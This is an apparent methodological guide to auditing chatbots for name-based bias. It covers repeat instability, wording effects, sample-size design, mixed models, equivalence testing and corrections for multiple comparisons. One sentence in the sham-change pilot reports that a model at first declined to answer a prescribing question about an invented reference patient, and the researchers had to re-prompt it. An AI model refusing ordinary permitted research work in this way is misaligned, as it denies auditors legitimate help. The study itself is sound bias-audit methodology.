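Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floors, so an auditor cannot use one model's floor for a similar model. A few repeats can also miss instability. Suzuki calculates that after five identical answers, the chance of a change on each run could still be as high as 45%.

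Bellibatlu and colleagues then tried to lower the floor by *majority voting*, which means asking five times and keeping the more common answer. This reduced the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a cut of 39% (interval 18% to 64%). But users normally see a single answer, and voting distorts the gap between groups. Five votes widen a 10-point gap to 18 points if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60, but shrink it to 2.5 points if they are 0.05 and 0.15.

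Setting the temperature to zero worked better on hardware the researchers controlled. On a laptop, it eliminated the floor in three of four models and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. In a model hosted by the company Groq, it reduced the floor from 10.0% to 2.4%. During those 400 requests, Groq's API returned 48 different fingerprints, which are codes meant to identify the server's configuration.

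The researchers reached the main model through Claude Code, which offered no temperature setting, so they measured the model's floor under a configuration they could not see. A floor measured one day also may not hold the next. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same conclusion in all five runs of a given prompt on each day, but for one or two prompts the conclusion changed between days. Auditors should therefore mix the identical repeats randomly with the test prompts, and measure the floor again if they return weeks later.

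### Recovering the direction

A flip rate counts a change from "yes" to "no" the same as a change from "no" to "yes". Bias usually pushes answers one way, so the direction contains most of the useful information. *McNemar's test* uses it. The auditor sends each scenario once with each name and sorts the pairs into four groups. These invented results for 100 scenarios match the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 above:

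| | Jamal: yes | Jamal: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Jake: yes** | 12 | 18 |
| **Jake: no** | 28 | 42 |

The 54 pairs that agree don't show a direction, so the test excludes them. The other 46 are *discordant*: 28 favour Jamal and 18 favour Jake. If the name had no effect in any scenario, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18% of the time. With 400 scenarios and the same proportions, the split would be 112 to 72, and this probability, the p-value, would fall to about 0.4%. The flip rate is 46% in both cases, and would still be 46% if the discordant pairs split evenly.

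The test does not need an estimate of the floor, because the product's randomness produces flips in both directions equally often, but it does need enough discordant pairs. When Suzuki used it to compare the two routes to Claude Haiku 4.5, the conclusion was unstable on four prompts only through Anthropic's API and on none only through Amazon's. Although all four pairs differed in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Reaching the usual 5% level takes at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction.

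Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the test with answer rates taken from their main model. When a cue raised the probability of "yes" by 10 points in every scenario, the test detected it in 44% of simulated audits with 100 scenarios and in 94% with 300. When the cue raised the probability in half of the scenarios and lowered it in the other half, the detection rate was only 5% even with 300. An auditor needs to repeat each scenario under both names to find such opposite effects, which leaves less of the budget for new scenarios.

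### Harmless rewording as a second source of noise

Repeating one prompt cannot show how the product responds to a different wording with the same meaning. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it changed slightly.

A model's decisions can change as well as its phrasing. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas in four wordings, with 30 repeats of each. The wordings included "they should do it" and "they should not do it", and the researchers counted disagreement with the second as support for the action. On average, support differed by 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable wordings. This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rewording, because language models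 are known to have difficulty with negation and two of the wordings stated a trade-off between a goal and an action.

If an auditor uses the same wordings for Jake and Jamal, any general effect of wording cancels out. Wording can still affect the comparison if the cue itself requires different wording, as dialect does, or if the name matters more in some wordings than in others. In the second case, fifty scenarios built on one template may all show the same quirk, so an auditor should not count them as 50 independent pieces of evidence for a general effect of the name.

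Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how serious this mistake can be. They asked language models to play invented shoppers, read a customer's message about a product, and say whether they would buy it. To create a comparison with no real difference, they divided 50 wordings of a message about buying sneakers into two sets. They applied the *sign test*, which counts how many shoppers prefer each set and treats the shoppers as independent.

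With 50 shoppers, ten wordings per set and five repeats, the sign test found a false difference in 31% to 71% of trials for nine of the ten models, instead of the expected 5%. (The tenth always answered "yes".) Each wording shifted the answers for many shoppers in the same direction, so the shoppers' results were not independent. With five wordings, doubling the repeats from five to ten raised the false-positive rate in eight models, because the test detected the effects of those particular wordings more reliably.

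These false positives arose because the two sets contained different wordings. The paper's equations, as written, add the same wording effect to both messages, so the effect would cancel. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the equations, and it applies most directly to audits whose conditions also differ in wording.

### Testing across wordings

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats each wording as one observation. For an audit of names, it would work as follows:

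1. Write several versions of the prompt and send each with both names in every scenario.
2. For each version, calculate the average difference between the names over all scenarios and repeats.
3. Average these differences over the versions.
4. Reverse the sign of each version's difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

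Suppose Jamal's offers are lower than Jake's in five of six versions, by $12, $8, $15, $9 and $7, and $3 higher in the sixth. On average, Jamal's offers are $8 lower. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, and four of these give an average gap of $8 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. If Jamal's offer had been lower in the sixth version too, the p-value would have been 2/64, or about 0.03.

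In the sneaker comparison with 50 shoppers and ten wordings, this test found a false difference in only 2% to 8% of trials for the same nine models. It loses power, though, because it reduces thousands of answers to one number per wording. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, using 50 shoppers, 20 wordings and five repeats, the test found a difference in every trial for the two models with 14 billion parameters, but in only 35% of trials for Ministral 3B and 7% for Qwen3 8B, partly because some models had only a weak preference. An audit that uses the same wordings for both names should have more power, because the general effects of wording cancel out.

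Using fewer wordings and more repeats, with the same total number of answers, made differences harder to detect. With five wordings and 20 repeats, detection for Ministral 3B fell from 35% to 11%. Even 11% may be too high, because an exact test on five wordings can never report a difference at the 5% level. Five differences have only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. An auditor needs at least six wordings, and preferably ten or more.

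### Changing an irrelevant detail

A cue might also change the answer simply because it changes the text. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to graduate economics problems. The share of correct answers fell by 12.3 percentage points across 38 models, 37 of which did worse. Such a shift is systematic, unlike random noise that pushes answers both ways, so neither more repeats nor McNemar's test would remove it.

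Control prompts can reveal such a shift with a *sham change*, a change to a detail that should not matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues used three controls in a small pilot. One repeated the reference patient's description exactly, another changed the patient's eye colour, and the third used an invented nationality to test whether an unfamiliar word alone would change the decision. The table shows how many of 24 decisions (six for each of four patients) differed from those for the reference patient.

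| Change to the description | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Eye colour | 2 |
| Invented nationality | 1 |
| Black woman with Medicaid | 6 |
| White man with limited English | 4 |
| Black man with private insurance | 3 |
| White woman with private insurance | 1 |
| White man with Medicaid | 0 |

In the controls, five decisions changed even though the description stayed the same. Without that comparison, the six changes for the Black woman with Medicaid (the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes) might have looked like evidence of bias. Four patients are too few to show an effect or rule one out.

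In the pilot, the model initially declined to answer the prescribing question for the reference patient, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were invented. Every comparison at that step, including the one between supposedly identical prompts, therefore involved two different prompts. An auditor who saves the exact text of every request can find such a mismatch by comparing the files.

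Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest believing a disparity only to the extent that its flip rate exceeds the highest rate among the three controls. By their own formula, this rule would miss most small effects. Comparing the direction and size of the changes is better. For example, if Jamal's offers are $10 below Jake's, the auditor can check whether a sham change, such as replacing Jake with another white-associated name like Connor, also moves the offer by about $10.

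## How many scenarios, names and repetitions are needed

An auditor who knows how much a product's answers vary can calculate how many prompts to send. The simplest calculation treats every answer as independent. It gives a useful minimum but does not show how to divide the prompts among scenarios, names and repeats.

### If every answer were independent

If the product answers only "yes" or "no", and about half of its answers are "yes", the variance of one answer is p(1 − p) = 0.25, where p is the share of "yes" answers. With n answers per group, the difference between the two groups' shares of "yes" answers has a standard error of √(0.5/n).

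The auditor reports a gap when the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the product treats the groups alike, this happens in 5% of audits. *Power* is the probability that it happens when there is a real gap. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its average. The true gap d must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

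n = 2.80² × 0.5 / d².

A gap of 10 percentage points (d = 0.10) takes about 390 answers per group, and a gap of 2 points takes about 9,800.

The same reasoning gives the *minimum detectable effect* of a finished design, which is 2.80 times its standard error. In the hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, the standard error of the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.023 points, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.064. They observed a gap of 0.047. If that was the true gap, they had about a 50% chance of detecting it, even before they corrected for testing 36 contrasts.

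The 0.5 in the formula is the sum of the two groups' variances, so it changes with the outcome. For shares of 5% and 7% it becomes 0.113, and the auditor needs about 2,200 answers per group. For bicycle offers with a standard deviation of $30 it becomes 2 × 30², and the auditor needs about 140 answers per name to detect a $10 gap. Testing 36 contrasts, with the 5% error rate divided equally among them, roughly doubles the number of answers needed for each. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes sixteen times as many answers as detecting the main effect.

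### Repeats of the same prompt

An auditor could collect 390 answers per group by sending one prompt 390 times with the name Jake and 390 times with Jamal. As in the bicycle example, the result would apply only to these two names in this scenario.

Counting repetitions as independent evidence for a wider claim is called *pseudoreplication*. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided it in an audit with about 2 billion data points by averaging all the scores for each entity before running any test. The strength of the evidence then depended on the number of entities, regardless of how many answers each one had. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since paraphrases of one question are not independent.

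Even a small shared component matters when each item has many answers. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages shift a model's judgements, analysed 8,387 scores from 63 items, or about 133 per item. Only 6.6% of the variance lay between items. A standard formula for the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is

8,387 / (1 + (133 − 1) × 0.066) ≈ 870.

The standard error is then about three times what 8,387 independent scores would give. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which accounting for repeated sampling of the same item could more than triple the standard error.

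### Dividing a budget among scenarios, names and repeats

Suppose an auditor writes S scenarios, uses K names per group in every scenario, and sends each prompt R times. This takes 2SKR prompts. The variance of the estimated gap is approximately

(variance of the effect across scenarios)/S + 2 × (variance between names)/K + 2 × (variance between repeats)/(SKR).

The first term arises because the gap may be larger in some scenarios than in others. Differences between scenarios in the general level of the answers cancel out, as in any blocked design. The second term reflects differences among names within the same group, and it has a factor of 2 because names differ within both groups. The third term reflects the product's own randomness.

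As an invented example, let the gap have a standard deviation of 5 points across scenarios, let names within a group have a standard deviation of 3 points, and let the repeat variance be 0.25. In squared percentage points these variances are 25, 9 and 2,500. With 40 scenarios, five names per group and five repeats, the variance of the estimated gap is

25/40 + 18/5 + 5,000/1,000 = 0.63 + 3.60 + 5.00 ≈ 9.2.

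The standard error is 3.0 points, and the 95% interval extends about 6.0 points to either side of the estimate. The table compares this design with four others.

| Scenarios | Names per group | Repeats | Prompts | Variance from scenarios | Variance from names | Variance from repeats | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 3.60 | 5.00 | ±6.0 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5.00 | ±4.9 |
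| 40 | 5 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.63 | 3.60 | 0.50 | ±4.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.06 | 3.60 | 0.50 | ±4.0 |
| 40 | 50 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.50 | ±2.4 |

Using ten times as many repeats narrows the interval from ±6.0 to ±4.3 points, while using ten times as many names narrows it to ±2.4 with the same number of prompts. More repeats reduce only the last term of the formula, while more names or scenarios reduce that term just as fast and also reduce another. Under this formula, adding repeats is therefore never the most precise way to use a given number of prompts, but it takes no extra writing.

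With 40 scenarios and five names per group, the interval can't shrink below ±4.0 points however many repeats the auditor adds. If the true gap is 5 points, this design has a 38% chance of detecting it with five repeats and at most a 68% chance with unlimited repeats.

An auditor who treated the 20,000 answers in the third design as independent would report an interval of ±1.4 points. If names and scenarios of this kind produced no gap on average, that auditor would wrongly report a gap in about half of audits.

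The repeat variance can be much lower than 0.25. For a yes-or-no answer, the repeat variance is half the instability floor. The clinical agent that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested had an instability floor of 8.7%, so its repeat variance averaged about 0.044. With that value, the first design's interval would be ±4.4 points, and names would account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

### Evidence from real budgets

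Published experiments support using many different prompts. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how often eight models endorsed 200 stereotyped statements, using 360 prompt templates that varied the task, role, perspective, tone and wording. They then simulated small audits with 200 answers per model. The result differed from the average over the full set by 10.6 percentage points when an audit used one template for all 200 statements, but by only 1.9 points when it spread the 200 answers at random over templates and statements.

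The gain would probably be smaller in an audit of names. Gan and colleagues measured the level of endorsement, whereas an audit of names measures the gap between groups, and wording effects that are the same for every group cancel out of that gap.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same calls on new questions and then on new wordings. On a safety benchmark, moving from one wording and one model grader to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. (MLCommons, which publishes that benchmark, funded Messing's salary.)

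In Messing's safety data, the choice of grader accounted for the largest share of the variance. The three-term formula has no place for it, and it leaves out several other sources of error:

- A name may have an unusual effect in only some scenarios. This adds 2 × (variance of that interaction)/(SK), which more repeats don't reduce.
- Scenarios built on one template can share a quirk, which adding more of them does not average out.
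- Names within a group may share another feature, such as the single surname per group in the audit by Salinas and colleagues. For surnames, their K was 1.
- Answers from the same hour may resemble each other because of server load or an update.

The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small when there are few names. If each group has five names and names are the main source of uncertainty, it should be about 2.3.

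### Names and scenarios as samples or as fixed

The formula treats the names and scenarios as samples from larger populations. If the auditor wants to know only about these ten names in these 40 scenarios, the first two terms disappear. The interval then becomes ±4.4 points for the first design and ±1.4 points for the third, the same ±1.4 that was wrong for the wider claim.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They separate *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of question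 scores, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

Scenarios are fixed when the claim is only about those scenarios. An auditor who tests the questions Amazon suggests to users of its shopping assistant, or checks whether a company has repaired a reported fault, does not need to generalise. A claim about "salary advice" or "Black-associated names" extends to scenarios or names that were not tested, so the interval has to include the variation among scenarios or names. Messing treats test items and wordings as samples but the model and its temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose those deliberately. An audit of three named chat products can treat the products as fixed for the same reason.

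Names treated as a sample are not necessarily representative. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) came closer to real sampling. The researchers drew first names at random from a dataset of 136,000, keeping those that belonged to one racial or ethnic group with a probability of at least 0.9. They had to relax this rule for Asian names because too few qualified. The results apply to people whose names are strongly associated with one group, a population that is narrower than the group itself but clearly defined.

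Auditors more often reuse a published list. Vohra and Ravikiran reused Lukk's names, which made the two studies easier to compare but provided no evidence about other names. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that psychologists who repeat an experiment should draw new stimuli as well as new participants, and often use more stimuli than before, because the first result may have come from quirks of the original stimuli. The same argument applies to the names and scenarios in an audit.

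The auditor must also decide what belongs in the population. In Messing's MMLU test, four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers before the models finished. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded it because it changed the task. Auditors should likewise set such rules before they see the results.

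### Mixed models

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates the average gap and the variation around it at the same time. For yes-or-no answers, one version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + u + (b + v) × group + w.

Here p is the probability of "yes", and *group* is −½ for one group and +½ for the other. The left side is the *log-odds*. When p is near 0.5, a change of 0.2 in the log-odds changes p by about 5 percentage points. The average gap between the groups is b. Each scenario has a u, its general tendency towards "yes", and a v, the amount by which its gap differs from the average. Each name has its own w. The model treats u, v and w as random draws from normal distributions and estimates their variances from the data.

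The model assumes that scenarios resemble each other to some extent, so it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. This is called *partial pooling*. In the first design, each scenario has 25 answers per group, so the gap in one scenario has a noise variance of 2 × 2,500/25 = 200, while the true gaps have a variance of only 25. If the average gap is 4 points and one scenario shows 22, the model keeps 25/(25 + 200), or one ninth, of the 18-point difference and estimates a gap of 6 points. This stops the auditor from presenting the noisiest scenario as the main finding.

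The variance estimates can also help auditors choose between adding questions and adding repeats. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which models scored about 83%. Models answered each word problem about tables more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. The reverse was true for logical fallacies. Repeats would therefore be relatively more useful for the fallacies than for the tables, where adding questions would help most. In the evaluation of 22 models, mixed models also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

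*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), fits such models by Bayesian methods. The analyst states in advance how plausible different values are (the *prior*), then uses the data to update those beliefs. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most tested reasoning. The HiBayES model placed the overall score midway between the two domains. Similarly, an auditor with 200 scenarios about salaries and 20 about legal problems has to decide whether to give equal weight to each scenario or to each subject.

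Luettgau and colleagues recommend their approach for small datasets, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Partial pooling makes such estimates more stable, but two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary in general. The prior in this example gave a 95% chance that the standard deviation between domains was below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two estimates were about 1.8 apart. An auditor with five names per group faces a similar problem and should check whether the interval changes under a different reasonable prior.

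Because each name belongs to only one group, a mixed model can also have trouble separating differences among names from the gap between groups, and the problem is easy to miss. When Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 ranking bundles to their original 150, their mixed model attributed the variation to names and gave an interval five times as wide as the one from the original bundles. They replaced it with a simpler regression that allows for similarity within a bundle. That regression has no term for variation among names, so its narrow interval applies most directly to the 40 names they used.

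Other results suggest that this mattered little in that study. The standard deviation between names was only 0.004 of the standard deviation of the scores, and leaving out any one name changed no main contrast by more than 0.02. Morla and colleagues used the same check in their benchmark, which rotated five names per group through 48 profiles. This check shows whether a single name drives the result, but not whether a feature shared by all the names does.

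### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas are approximate when there are few names, when nearly every answer is "yes", or when some prompts get refusals. A simulation can include these complications. The auditor assumes a true gap, such as 5 points, and values for the three variances. A program draws an effect for every scenario and name, generates yes-or-no answers from the resulting probabilities, and runs the planned analysis on them. It repeats this 1,000 times. The estimated power is the share of simulated audits with a significant gap. At 80% power, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

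The auditor should also run the same program with a true gap of zero. About 5% of the simulated audits should report a gap. If 15% do, the analysis is probably treating related answers as independent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking the prior in a similar way, by generating data from the model before fitting it and checking that the results look plausible.

### What five runs can show

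Many auditors choose the number of repeats by habit. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines how this affects studies of which brands chatbots recommend. It reanalyses five datasets, all from Żatuchin's earlier studies. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product.

The paper also includes a correction, because the analysis code for the first version had replaced the study data with synthetic data. Żatuchin recalculated the affected results from the real data and withdrew the original advice to use fixed numbers of runs for exploratory, confirmatory and rigorous audits.

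The revised version simulates an audit of one model with one prompt under two conditions, such as a gift for a man and a gift for a woman. The outcome is the number of brands in each answer. The effect size is *Cliff's delta*, the probability that a random answer from one condition contains more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it contains fewer. The table gives the power of a rank-based test.

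| Effect (Cliff's delta) | 5 runs per condition | 10 runs per condition | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (0.33) | 0.05–0.10 | 0.22–0.32 | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 0.15–0.19 | 0.43–0.63 | 15–25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 0.28–0.32 | 0.66–0.86 | 10–15 |

With five runs, the test would miss a large effect more than four times out of five. With three, it could never reach the 5% level, since six answers can form two groups of three in only 20 ways and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20. Żatuchin also tested the calculation on ChatGPT's answers to 100 runs of a political questionnaire, collected by another team. For large effects, median power was 0.43 with five runs and reached 0.80 with ten. The simulated power figures are therefore somewhat low for that dataset, but five runs were too few in both the simulation and the dataset.

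Yet the same paper reports that five runs can be highly reliable. The reliability coefficient is

G = (variance between prompts) / (variance between prompts + variance between repeats/R).

G was 0.96 at five runs across 250 different questions about which brands lead a category. It was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52, across five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, which differed in the recipient. The 250 questions produced very different numbers of brands, so a few runs were enough to tell them apart. The gift prompts produced similar numbers, and noise hid any differences.

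The gift prompts resemble an audit far more than the 250 questions do, because an audit also compares versions of the same request. A high G across scenarios shows that some scenarios get higher answers than others. The audit removes that difference by comparing names within each scenario, so a high G does not show that five runs can detect a gap between names.

Żatuchin now recommends a pilot of about ten runs to estimate the variance between repeats and the variance between prompts. With G set to 0.80, the number of runs needed is R = 4 × (variance between repeats)/(variance between prompts). This is one run for the 250 questions and 56 for the gift prompts, though no upper limit on the second number could be estimated from the data. In a preregistered test on three datasets from other teams, ten-run pilots predicted the reliability of longer series to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. The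 method for estimating reliability therefore seems sound, but an auditor has to apply it to the gap and plan for power separately.

### From pilot to final sample

Small pilots estimate variances poorly, especially with yes-or-no answers. Suppose the true values are those in the invented example, and a pilot uses 20 scenarios, 20 names per group and two repeats, for 1,600 prompts. By a rough calculation, this pilot could not rule out a standard deviation of 6 points between names, which is twice the true value, or a standard deviation of 11 points across scenarios. The final design should allow for standard deviations this large.

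1. State the claim and the smallest gap that would matter, such as 5 points. Decide whether the claim extends to other names and scenarios, and define the populations they come from.

2. Run a pilot with many names and scenarios and at least two repeats. The repeats are necessary here because the auditor can't otherwise separate the product's randomness from the other sources of variation.

3. Estimate the variances and their upper limits without looking at the gap itself, so that a promising early result doesn't influence the design.

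4. Put both sets of values into the formula. For a 5-point gap and 80% power, the true values in the example call for about 50 scenarios, 50 names per group and one repeat, or 5,000 prompts. The upper limits call for about 100 scenarios and 65 names per group, or 13,000 prompts. If the upper limits were correct, the smaller design could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points.

5. Compare the design with the budget. At the price Geiger and colleagues paid in 2024, 13,000 short answers through an API would cost about $3.50. On a website where quotas or typing limit the audit to 200 prompts, 20 scenarios with five names per group could detect a gap of about 21 points. An auditor in that position should look only for large effects, or choose an outcome with less random variation.

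6. Simulate the full analysis with the chosen numbers, once with the gap that matters and once with no gap. If the false-positive rate is well above 5%, change the analysis before collecting the data.

7. Fix the sample size and the analysis in writing, then send the prompts in random order. Repeat a random tenth of them to measure the instability floor during the main run. An auditor who tests the results after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant gap, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

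## What a wide interval or a null result allows an auditor to say

Suppose a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor in 100 of 200 answers to Jake and in 90 of 200 answers to Jamal. The rates are 50% and 45%, so their ratio is 0.90. To calculate an interval for a ratio, the auditor works with its logarithm, which has a standard error of approximately

√((1 − 0.50)/(200 × 0.50) + (1 − 0.45)/(200 × 0.45)) ≈ 0.105.

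The logarithm of 0.90 is about −0.105. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.312 and 0.101, which convert to a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.73 to 1.11. The chatbot may treat the two men alike, or it may recommend a doctor to Jamal 27% less often. With 1,000 answers per name and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.82 to 0.99. Both intervals are calculated as if the answers were independent, so a claim about other names or scenarios would need a wider interval.

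### The four-fifths rule

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in employment. If an employer hires half of its white applicants, and no other group has a higher rate, then a rate below 40% for any group would count as such evidence. The interval from 0.73 to 1.11 contains both 0.80 and 1, so the auditor cannot say whether the chatbot would breach the rule, or even whether it treats the two names differently.

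The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the ratio alone does not settle the matter. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider data from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

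The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims. The National Law Review also reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the EEOC's interpretive parts of the guidelines.

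The rule is only an illustration for chat advice. It concerns an employer's decisions about real applicants, whereas a chatbot that gives advice doesn't select anyone, and its rates depend on which prompts the auditor wrote. The ratio also depends on which answers the auditor counts. If 95% of answers to one group and 90% of answers to another recommend a doctor, the ratio is 0.95. If the auditor instead counts the answers that don't recommend a doctor, the rates are 5% and 10%, and the second group's rate is twice the first's. An auditor should therefore report both rates and their difference along with the ratio.

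### Three verdicts

An interval can support three verdicts: the auditor found a difference, the auditor showed that any difference is smaller than a stated margin, or the data are inconclusive. The table applies these verdicts to invented results, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Answers per group | Rates | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
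| 200 | 50% / 38% | 2.3 to 21.7 | 3.9 to 20.1 | Difference found |
| 200 | 50% / 45% | −4.8 to 14.8 | −3.2 to 13.2 | No conclusion |
| 4,000 | 50% / 49.5% | −1.7 to 2.7 | −1.3 to 2.3 | Bounded below 5 points |
| 10,000 | 50% / 48% | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Difference found, and bounded below 5 points |

Of the second and third results, only the second is compatible with a gap of 14 points, but an ordinary significance test does not distinguish them because neither is significant. The last result shows that a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin.

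Equivalence tests, like those Vohra and Ravikiran ran, can justify the claim that a gap is small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its performance, notes that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. The study's registered plan therefore stated that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

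### Two one-sided tests

The usual method for showing equivalence is *TOST*, short for two one-sided tests. Before collecting the data, the auditor sets an *equivalence margin*, a difference too small to matter. The auditor then tests whether the data rule out a gap as large as the margin, with one test for each direction. If both tests rule it out at the 5% level, the auditor can call the groups equivalent within that margin.

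In the third row, the estimated gap is 0.5 points and its standard error is 1.12. The upper margin is (5 − 0.5)/1.12 ≈ 4.0 standard errors above the estimate, and the lower margin is (5 + 0.5)/1.12 ≈ 4.9 below it. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so both tests succeed. In the second row, the estimate is exactly on the upper margin, so the test against that margin fails. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margins gives the same results. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

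Showing equivalence has its own sample-size requirement. Suppose about half of the answers are favourable and the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. The auditor needs about 1,700 independent answers per group if the true gap is zero, and about 3,400 if it is 2 points, because the estimate then lies closer to the margin. If the margin is 2 points and there is no true gap, the auditor needs about 10,700 per group.

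### Who sets the margin

It matters who chooses the margin, the largest gap that still counts as fair, because a company that wants a clean result can make almost any product look fair by setting it wide enough. An auditor who wants a finding benefits from a test too small to show equivalence. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) takes the margin from the tolerances in existing regulatory guidance. Its test assumes the gap is at least that large unless the firm shows that it is smaller. Under an ordinary significance test, the firm passes unless the data prove a gap, so it is more likely to pass if it supplies little data.

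Auditors of chat advice usually have no official tolerance to use. They can ask people affected by the advice, or experts in the subject, how large a difference would change a decision, then publish the margin they choose and their reasons. Reporting results for several margins helps readers who disagree with that choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points for comparing models in pairs, and also gave results for 3 and 7 points.

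An auditor can also avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the second row of the table, that margin is 13.2 points, so the auditor could write that the data exclude a gap larger than about 13 points in either direction. This does not show that the groups are equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and treats a result as inconclusive when its bound is wider than any defensible margin.

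Small gaps can also add up across many users. If a chatbot recommends a doctor to one group 1 percentage point less often, a million requests from that group produce 10,000 fewer recommendations. Gaps can also compound when one person faces several decisions. If five screening steps each pass one group at 95% of the other's rate, the first group's overall rate is 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the other's. The whole process then fails the four-fifths rule even though each step satisfies it. A margin for a single answer should therefore reflect how many people use the product and how often each relies on it.

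### False discoveries among many comparisons

An audit of several groups, outcomes and models can involve hundreds of tests. Even if there are no true gaps, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

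An auditor who uses the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* accepts a few false findings to miss fewer real ones. The procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Kline and colleagues used this standard to identify discriminating employers.

Suppose an auditor compares four groups with a reference group on two outcomes, which makes eight tests. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/8.

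| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.01250 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.02500 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.180 | 0.03750 | No |
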